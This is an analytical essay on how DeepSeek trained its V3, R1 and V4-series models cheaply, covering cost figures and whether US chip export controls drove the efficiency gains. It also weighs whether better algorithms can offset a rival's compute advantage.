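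DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which splits the work into small pieces and moves the data for one piece while the chip calculates another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server it is sent to, and faster links inside that server then carry it to the right chips.

These methods hid most of the delay, but DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 (about 15%) for communication. Zhao and colleagues also measured about two seconds of idle time in each 20-second training step. The chips ran at 39% to 44% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, depending on how one counts the computation in attention.

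### How R1 learned to reason

R1 started from the base version of V3, which DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, describes a first experiment called R1-Zero that used only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. DeepSeek chose problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems with a single correct answer and coding tasks where the code must pass tests.

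For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded the correct ones, with an additional reward for the required format. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second model, often as large as the first, which older methods train to estimate how good an answer should be.

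R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 512 answers at each step, or about 5.3 million in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write much longer answers and to go back over its mistakes. This improved its results but increased the compute needed for each answer, since every token a model writes uses compute.

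R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The formula from the first section gives V3's training compute:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

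This is about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek calculated the cost from chip hours, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It later published a similar calculation for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $10,000 |
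| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Turning V3 into a reasoning model took about 5% as many chip hours as building V3. Because R1 was built from V3, its full cost includes the cost of V3 as well as the $294,000 that is sometimes mistaken for the total.

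DeepSeek's numbers are at least consistent with each other, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted them. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, somewhat more than the simple formula gives, probably because the formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Dividing this total by the chip hours of the main run gives 386 trillion operations a second for each chip, close to the 385 trillion the engineers measured.

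*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a check on DeepSeek's own figures, which could agree with each other and still be wrong. It used general formulas to estimate that training V3 required 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's, mainly because it implies a lower hourly rate per chip.

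The bigger problem is that people misread the $5.6 million figure. It is roughly what someone who already had the design, code and data would pay to rent chips for the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, failed earlier attempts, the purchase of the cluster and the cost of serving users.

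V3 was also trained on solutions generated by an internal version of R1, and the cost table has no entry for training that version. The R1 figures also exclude DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

Outside estimates of the hardware behind DeepSeek give a better sense of the investment than the reported cost of V3, which was trained on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. According to CSIS, High-Flyer had spent $180 million on data centres by mid-2022. That is 32 times V3's reported cost, though High-Flyer also used the data centres' chips for trading.

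### How much of the saving was new?

DeepSeek compared V3 with leading models of 2024 on a range of tests. In the table below, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and SimpleQA measures factual knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

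| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 37 | 405 | 72 | unpublished | unpublished |
| Operations per training token (billions) | 250 | 2,448 | 394 | unpublished | unpublished |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
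| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 was competitive with the best American models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better at science questions and at fixing software, and GPT-4o answered more factual questions correctly. V3's large lead in mathematics probably comes partly from training on solutions generated by R1.

Meta trained Llama using 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek used on its H800s. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama needed almost ten times as many operations per token. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from V3 using so few parameters for each token. DeepSeek's other techniques kept it from losing that advantage to slow communication between chips.

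Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms raise efficiency threefold a year. At that rate, the five months between Llama's release and V3's would have brought a saving of about 1.6 times, far less than the tenfold saving. But the comparison with Llama exaggerates V3's advance, because Meta had chosen a dense design when designs that needed less compute already existed. V3 needed only about a third fewer operations per token than Qwen2.5 72B, which came out three months before it, though V3 was also the better model.

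Not all of V3's advantage over Llama came from its architecture, either. Before either model had its final training, V3 was much better at code and mathematics, but Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English writing. DeepSeek had increased the share of code and mathematics in its training data, so part of V3's apparent efficiency may come from that choice of data.

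Many of the ideas were also older than V3. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time. DeepSeek had combined many small experts with compressed attention in V2, seven months earlier. V3's new contributions were its method of balancing the experts, the DualPipe schedule and 8-bit training on such a large model. Zhao and colleagues say that no earlier open model of that size had used 8-bit training.

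*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws". DeepSeek used some of the compute it saved to build bigger models, since V3 needed about 60% more operations per token than V2.

### Efficiency gains in V4 and V4.1-Flash

After V3, DeepSeek concentrated on processing long texts with less compute. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, may need to reread hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, documents and earlier results. With ordinary attention, a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention, used in V3.2, reduces this work by selecting the most relevant earlier tokens for each token and comparing it only with those.

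V4 first merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then selects among the merged entries. Some of its layers compress the cache more heavily and skip the selection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the compute.

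V4.1-Flash goes further by splitting its layers in half. Most of the input passes through only the first half. The second half uses the first half's output and also runs when the model generates text, so reading a token uses half as many parameters as generating one. Several layers also share one cache, which stores its entries as 4-bit numbers.

DeepSeek reports that, as a result, V4.1-Flash's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, 1/79 of V3's and 1/437 of its first model's. A million tokens would take 70 gigabytes at V3's rate but less than one gigabyte in V4.1-Flash. Some of the saved memory goes to a bigger model, since V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, plus another 196 billion in a lookup table.

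The same formula gives a rough figure for the compute that each model's main training run used.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
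| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The figure for V4.1-Flash assumes that all 16 billion parameters are used for every training token. All the figures exclude reinforcement learning and the compute used to compare tokens with each other, which is greater for models trained on long texts.

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro's base model five months later with less than half the training compute. But DeepSeek's largest training run also grew, with V4-Pro taking about three times as much compute as V3.

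Better architecture explains only part of V4.1-Flash's progress. DeepSeek also credits better training data. In the stages after the main training run, it used more practice tasks and more reinforcement learning, but says it introduced no new algorithms. The additional practice also takes compute, and the published training figures do not show how much.

The savings are clearest in the prices users pay. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the model's launch, lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Prices double at peak hours. An agent that rereads two million cached tokens, takes in 100,000 new ones and writes 20,000 would cost a little over three cents off-peak. Most of the text in such a task is cached input, and DeepSeek cut the price of cached input by 60% with the new model.

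Outside tests also suggest that DeepSeek's main strength is value for money. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article about an earlier update to V4-Flash, found that the updated model came close to closed models at well under half their cost per task. Franzen reports that early outside evidence on V4.1-Flash likewise pointed to good performance for the price, but not to a clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

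## Did the sanctions cause the efficiency gains?

The sanctions shaped how DeepSeek connected its chips and probably how many it used, but most of the techniques that made V3 cheap to train would have been worth using anyway. DeepSeek became efficient after the sanctions began, but whether they were the cause depends on what it would have done if it could have bought as many H100s as it could afford.

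### Why scarcity might produce efficiency

Induced innovation is the economic theory that when an input becomes scarce or expensive, researchers work harder on ways to use less of it. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in 1932 to explain why high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Likewise, a lab that cannot buy more chips has more to gain from halving the compute it needs than a lab that can.

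Export restrictions have spurred innovation in other industries. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, cite research on China's own restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. When China cut its export quotas in 2010, industries around the world that depended on these metals innovated more.

Brookings argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" in AI, and that American labs with abundant compute felt less pressure to use it well. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said that sanctions had "backed Chinese companies into a corner" where they had to be far more efficient. In *China's DeepSeek*, an opinion article for China Daily, Flores (2025) quoted him in support of the Chinese argument. Brookings and Sheehan offer informed judgments about incentives, but neither estimates how much of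 the efficiency work would have happened without the sanctions.

Chinese labs also had other reasons to economise. In a later comparison of Chinese and American AI strategies, Brookings attributed the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and far less access to capital than their American rivals have. Many Chinese start-ups would therefore have had to economise even without export controls. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips but had much less money than OpenAI or Google, and it released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before DeepSeek's V3.

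### Which techniques answered a sanctioned limit?

Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800 had slower links between chips inside a server. This common method splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, which then have to exchange results at every layer. The team also relied on fast network connections between servers to make up for the slower links.

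The controls seem to have limited the size of the cluster too. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. Without the controls, DeepSeek might well have trained a larger model, or the same model faster.

Other techniques have a weaker connection to the sanctions. For example, DeepSeek's rule that each token may go to experts on at most four servers reduces traffic between servers, but the export rules had slowed the links inside them. With H800s, data moves about four times as fast inside a server as between servers. With H100s, it would move about nine times as fast, so DeepSeek would have had even more reason to use the rule.

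| Technique | What it saves | Link to the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Strong: the H800's links were slower |
| DualPipe scheduling | Time spent waiting for data | Partial: the H800 made the delays worse, but large mixture-of-experts models have them on any chip |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Weak: the controls did not slow this network |
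| Mixture-of-experts | Calculation | None specific |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory | None specific |
| 8-bit training | Calculation and memory | None specific: the H100 has the same 8-bit hardware |
| R1's reinforcement learning | A second model to judge answers | None specific |

The techniques that saved the most are in the lower half of the table. The main one, the mixture-of-experts design, would have saved just as much computation on H100s. A general shortage of chips could still have made DeepSeek more interested in all these methods. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng told the journalist Lily Yu that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get stronger models from limited resources.

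But scarcity alone doesn't easily explain the origin of multi-head latent attention. Liang told Yu that a young researcher had reviewed how attention methods had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. According to The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), a second translation of the conversation, Liang also said that staff with an idea could use the training clusters at any time without approval. DeepSeek may have been short of chips compared with OpenAI, but its researchers had enough to try out speculative ideas.

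The link to the controls is much clearer for software written for Huawei's Ascend chips. Few developers would adapt their programs to a weaker chip with immature software if they could freely buy Nvidia's. Nvidia's head of research has said that Chinese AI researchers are now writing programs for Huawei because of the export limits. PC Gamer pointed out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since the restrictions cost it a lot of money. Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in chips has also encouraged the switch. The controls helped cause this innovation, but much of it rebuilds for Huawei what Nvidia's customers already have, which is not a net gain in efficiency.

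### What DeepSeek had before the controls

High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls, after years of smaller purchases. In a May 2023 interview with Yu, published in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang said that the fund had gone from one graphics card to 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. Its first AI supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 graphics cards and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 the fund invested 1 billion yuan in Firefly II, which housed the A100s.

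Flores writes that Liang anticipated the controls and stockpiled chips. Liang himself said the purchases were "mainly driven by curiosity" about what AI could do. He recalled that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had made clear that progress would need a lot of compute. According to Fortune (2025), which cited the *Financial Times*, people who knew Liang at the time saw the chips as an eccentric hobby.

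The H800 was a legal and only slightly weaker substitute for the H100 until October 2023, so DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of its chips than by their quality. It could also have economised because it expected tighter rules.

DeepSeek's engineers had also learned to save computing time before the controls. CSIS notes that High-Flyer has done high-frequency trading, where firms work obsessively on the speed of their computers so they can react to news a few billionths of a second before their rivals. Trading firms care most about how quickly a single answer arrives, whereas AI training depends more on how much work a whole cluster can do in a month. But the skills overlap enough that leading American AI labs told CSIS they recruit engineers from high-frequency trading.

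### Efficiency was already improving

AI developers had been cutting the compute they needed for about a decade before the first chip controls. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms had halved the compute required for a given level of performance about every eight months over the previous twelve years. Twelve years contain 18 periods of eight months, so the total reduction is:

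2^18 ≈ 262,000-fold

This is about 2.8-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold. The controls had been in force for only a little over two of those twelve years. RAND also gives an example of the combined effect of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

If the sanctions had caused a large jump in efficiency, Chinese labs should have moved clearly ahead of this trend after 2022. CSIS saw DeepSeek's models as a continuation of the trend. V3 used much less compute than Llama partly because Meta chose a dense design.

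After the first year and a half of controls, Chinese labs were less efficient than the international leaders. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese models were behind by a factor of two in model design and training methods, and perhaps by another factor of two in how much they learned from their data. Together, these gaps could mean that a Chinese lab needed four times the compute for the same result. CSIS interprets a similar remark by Liang as describing the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, but in the interview he attributed the gap to models and data. Some of DeepSeek's later progress was therefore probably catching up with methods that better-supplied labs already had.

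Competition also pushes companies to find cheaper methods, whether or not they can import chips. RAND points out that American companies, too, work to get more from a fixed amount of compute, and cites smaller models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In China, DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024 by offering V2 for 1 yuan per million tokens, which Yu put at about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

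### Studies of the effect

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how the controls affected Chinese AI research. The researchers searched AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as compression, efficient training and running models on small devices. They tracked the difference between the Chinese and American counts from a baseline of the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip controls. China's count rose relative to America's in several of these areas.

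This is what induced innovation predicts, but the rapid growth of Chinese AI research over these years could also explain it. The comparison uses the number of efficiency papers, not their share of each country's AI research. Suppose Chinese researchers went from 1,000 efficiency papers to 2,000 while American researchers went from 1,000 to 1,300. China would gain 700 papers on the United States, but if its output on every other AI topic had also doubled, its priorities would not have changed. The data also start only three quarters before the controls, too late to show whether the Chinese lead was already growing.

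Jin and colleagues also compared activity on GitHub before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Developers on GitHub "fork" a project by copying its code into their own accounts. After these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the researchers associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

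Jin and colleagues inferred location from the time of day, counting every fork up to the 17th hour as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so if the study used those times unchanged, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during most of Europe's working day and during the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release could have prompted many forks. Forks show interest in open models but are weak evidence of efficiency gains. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim to have shown that the controls caused them.

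*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Scores were rising in most countries during those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the increase. The paper proposes further tests of how labs adapted.

Two studies of older American controls have stronger designs but reach different results. Liu and colleagues examined a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. After the rule, research and development spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1% relative to the others, and patent applications rose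 by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

The two groups of goods differed somewhat, because officials had considered military importance and whether buyers could find the goods elsewhere. The results also measure effort better than success, since a firm that can no longer import a machine may spend 50% more on research and still end up with a worse machine.

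The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that American sanctions reduced innovation. It compared 182 Chinese companies on the US government's Entity List with similar unlisted companies. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The listed companies went on to file fewer and less important patents, and the decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

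Neither study tests the chip controls. The 2007 rule covered mostly older industrial technology, and Cao and colleagues' data end in 2021. The Entity List cuts companies off from partners as well as products, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek was less exposed to losing partners, since everyone on its V2 team came from within China, according to Liang.

The studies agree that restrictions encouraged innovation among domestic suppliers. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies whose technology the sanctioned fields used. This is a better precedent for Huawei's chip business than for DeepSeek's algorithms.

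### More efficient, but better off?

Controls can push research towards efficiency and still leave a country's AI developers worse off. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that American companies advance the most compute-intensive work while Chinese firms, short of chips, concentrate on cheaper and less capable models. If he is right, the shortage has changed the direction of Chinese research, though not necessarily to one the labs would have chosen.

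To come out ahead, a lab would have to gain more from the extra efficiency than it lost in compute. Suppose a lab would have tripled its efficiency in a year anyway, and the controls push it to quadruple it instead. They are responsible only for the difference, a gain of one third. If they also halve the lab's compute, its effective compute at the end of the year is:

- without controls: 1 × 3 = 3
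- with controls: 0.5 × 4 = 2

In this invented example, the lab is a third worse off although it is more efficient, and it would have to keep at least three quarters of its chips to break even.

A shortage of compute can also slow the search for better algorithms. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3, and every such experiment takes compute. Liang said in 2023 that research needs more computing power than copying an existing model because it requires many experiments and comparisons. RAND argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field.

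Under tighter controls, DeepSeek's methods would have had to make up for much weaker chips. RAND notes that if the H800 had been banned from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use chips like the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. At that rate, training V3 on the same number of chips would have taken about a year instead of less than two months, though the H20's faster links between chips might have saved some of that time.

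Some American writers think the controls helped China overall. Lawfare argues that the gap between the two countries narrowed during three years of restrictions, and that the effort to preserve the American lead may have sped up its loss. It reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that Chinese models have become popular, which low prices help to explain. The controls may still have worked, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

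CSIS thinks that China might already have overtaken the United States without the controls. It notes that before the controls, Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American companies and spending nearly as much on data centres. CSIS is also speculating, but it considers how China would have done with more chips, which people who say that sanctions helped usually don't.

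## Does better efficiency cancel an advantage in compute?

Better algorithms help a lab that is short of chips, but they also help its better-equipped rivals. If every lab gets the same improvement, the lab with fewer chips can match the leader's earlier results, but it still has the same fraction of the leader's compute. Efficiency cancels the leader's advantage only if it helps the weaker lab more, or if extra compute stops being useful.

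### Access and performance

If a new method gets the same result as an old one with a quarter of the compute, a lab that adopts it has four times the effective compute, as if it had four times as many chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as part of this gain because better data also reduces the compute a model needs.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, including for the developer with the largest budget. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data that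 AI systems need.

Suppose lab A trains with 10^26 FLOP and lab B with 5 × 10^24. Someone then publishes a method that makes both labs four times as efficient.

| | Lab A | Lab B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 20-fold |
| Effective compute after | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20-fold |

If a capability appears at 10^25 effective FLOP, only lab A has it at first. With the new method, lab B gets it too, without buying more chips. But lab A has also moved ahead and may now have capabilities that no lab had before. Chinese commentary on DeepSeek in early 2025 mostly described the access effect and ignored the performance effect.

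This example assumes that both labs get the method at the same time and keep their physical compute constant. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers often keep their best methods secret and increase their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's weights narrows that lead, because other developers can use the model without paying to train it.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. They found signs of both effects. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 50-fold, but at the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

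The fixed score was only 15% after correcting for guesses, so the 50-fold fall may not apply to harder tasks. The frontier result relies heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 took. The study also estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, which would offset only a small part of a 20-fold gap in compute.

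### How long does it take to catch up?

If lab B's physical compute stays fixed, it must wait for better algorithms to carry it to lab A's present level. Each time the compute required for that level halves, B's effective compute doubles. The wait is therefore:

lag = halving time of required compute × log2(A's compute ÷ B's compute)

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, efficiency gains would take about 35 months to make up a 20-fold gap in compute (4.3 halvings × 8 months). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that halving time using models from 2012 to 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of about two to 22 months. Across that interval, making up the gap could take anywhere from nine months to almost eight years.

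Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, much less than the 35 months the formula gives. This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because the formula leaves out several things that shorten the lag.

The most important may be that lab B keeps getting more chips. If both labs quadruple their compute every year, A's advantage stays at 20-fold, but B reaches A's old level sooner because its compute and its algorithms are both improving. The formula becomes:

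lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ [ln(yearly efficiency gain) + ln(yearly compute growth)]

Fourfold growth in compute is close to the historical trend for notable models, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put at 4.1-fold a year. At that rate the lag falls from 35 months to 15. Export controls that stopped B's compute from growing would lengthen the lag again, even if its algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

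Efficiency may also be improving faster than the eight-month figure implies. Epoch AI surveyed estimates of yearly efficiency gains in the first and largest stage of training, and their error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The survey author's best guess, including later stages, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found even faster progress in recent models. It tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several scores. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold by a weighted average.

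| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Lag if B's compute is fixed | Lag if both labs' compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 35 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |

*All lags assume that lab A has 20 times lab B's compute.*

The faster rates fit the observed lag better but are less certain. In MIRI's data, the yearly gain ranged from about twofold at one score to nearly 30,000-fold at another. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that developers may tune newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Using these rates to explain why followers are close behind is also somewhat circular, since the rates measure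 how quickly followers have caught up.

Followers can also copy leaders' methods, and a lab that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments that came before it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap between open and closed models as cyclical. A leading lab makes an advance, such as reasoning, and pulls ahead until others work out how to reproduce it. Distillation also helps followers catch up faster.

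Finally, 20-fold may be the wrong ratio for the models being compared. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With a tenfold gap and an eight-month halving time, the basic formula gives 27 months instead of 35.

Copying and distillation could change the ratio between the labs as well as shorten the lag, because they help a follower more than a leader. Epoch AI examined whether such advantages could make up for having a tenth of the frontier's compute. It found little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover better methods faster, and noted that leading labs can copy published ideas too. Distillation looked more promising, perhaps reducing the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities. The analysis concluded that discovery,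 copying and distillation together probably would not close a tenfold gap, but stressed that the evidence was limited.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The example so far assumes that a new method gives every lab the same gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with old and new techniques. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and about 1/29 to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

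Most of the other techniques they tested gave the same modest gain at every size. Extrapolating their results to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

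If the next big improvement also works best at large scale, it will widen the gap. If it makes lab A four times as efficient but lab B only twice as efficient, A's advantage in effective compute rises from 20-fold to 40-fold. A lab with few chips might overlook such a method, because it would look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

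The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for efficiency gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that gains grow with scale but offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because labs kept making their runs larger. If so, labs with less compute might find methods that suit them better.

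All the leading Chinese labs already use Transformers, so the largest gain in the study gives neither them nor American labs an advantage today. That gain mainly shows that past progress does not reliably predict how much the next method will help labs of different sizes.

Finding new methods also takes compute, although perhaps not very much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers did not need to train new models to prove that they worked.

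Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. This is some of the best evidence for the Chinese argument, since even a lab under tight restrictions would have far more than eight chips. But the estimates cover only published experiments, and leave out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a technique holds up at scale. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used also rose about 2.5-fold a year.

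Spending by AI companies suggests that experiments take much more compute than the published papers show. Epoch AI reports that experiments account for most compute spending at AI labs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab may need only a few chips to develop a good idea, but many more to find out which of its ideas will work in its next large model.

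Economists have tried to estimate whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that researchers could readily replace compute in one model of AI research, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still found it unclear whether experiments need to grow in this way.

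### Reasoning, agents and the Jevons paradox

Training is only part of the demand for chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but each answer takes much more compute to generate. AI agents add to this demand because they may generate tokens for hours.

V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token, or two for each active parameter. Suppose a service built on it answers a billion questions a day, writing 1,000 tokens each time. The service would use 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day, matching the compute of V3's main training run in about 45 days. If reasoning made the answers ten times as long, that would take about four and a half days. These volumes are hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out the compute needed to read the questions, but it shows how a model that takes relatively little compute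 to train can still need many chips to run.

More chips also let a company run more agents at once, including agents that do its own research. A rival with an equally good model but fewer chips could not do as much with it.

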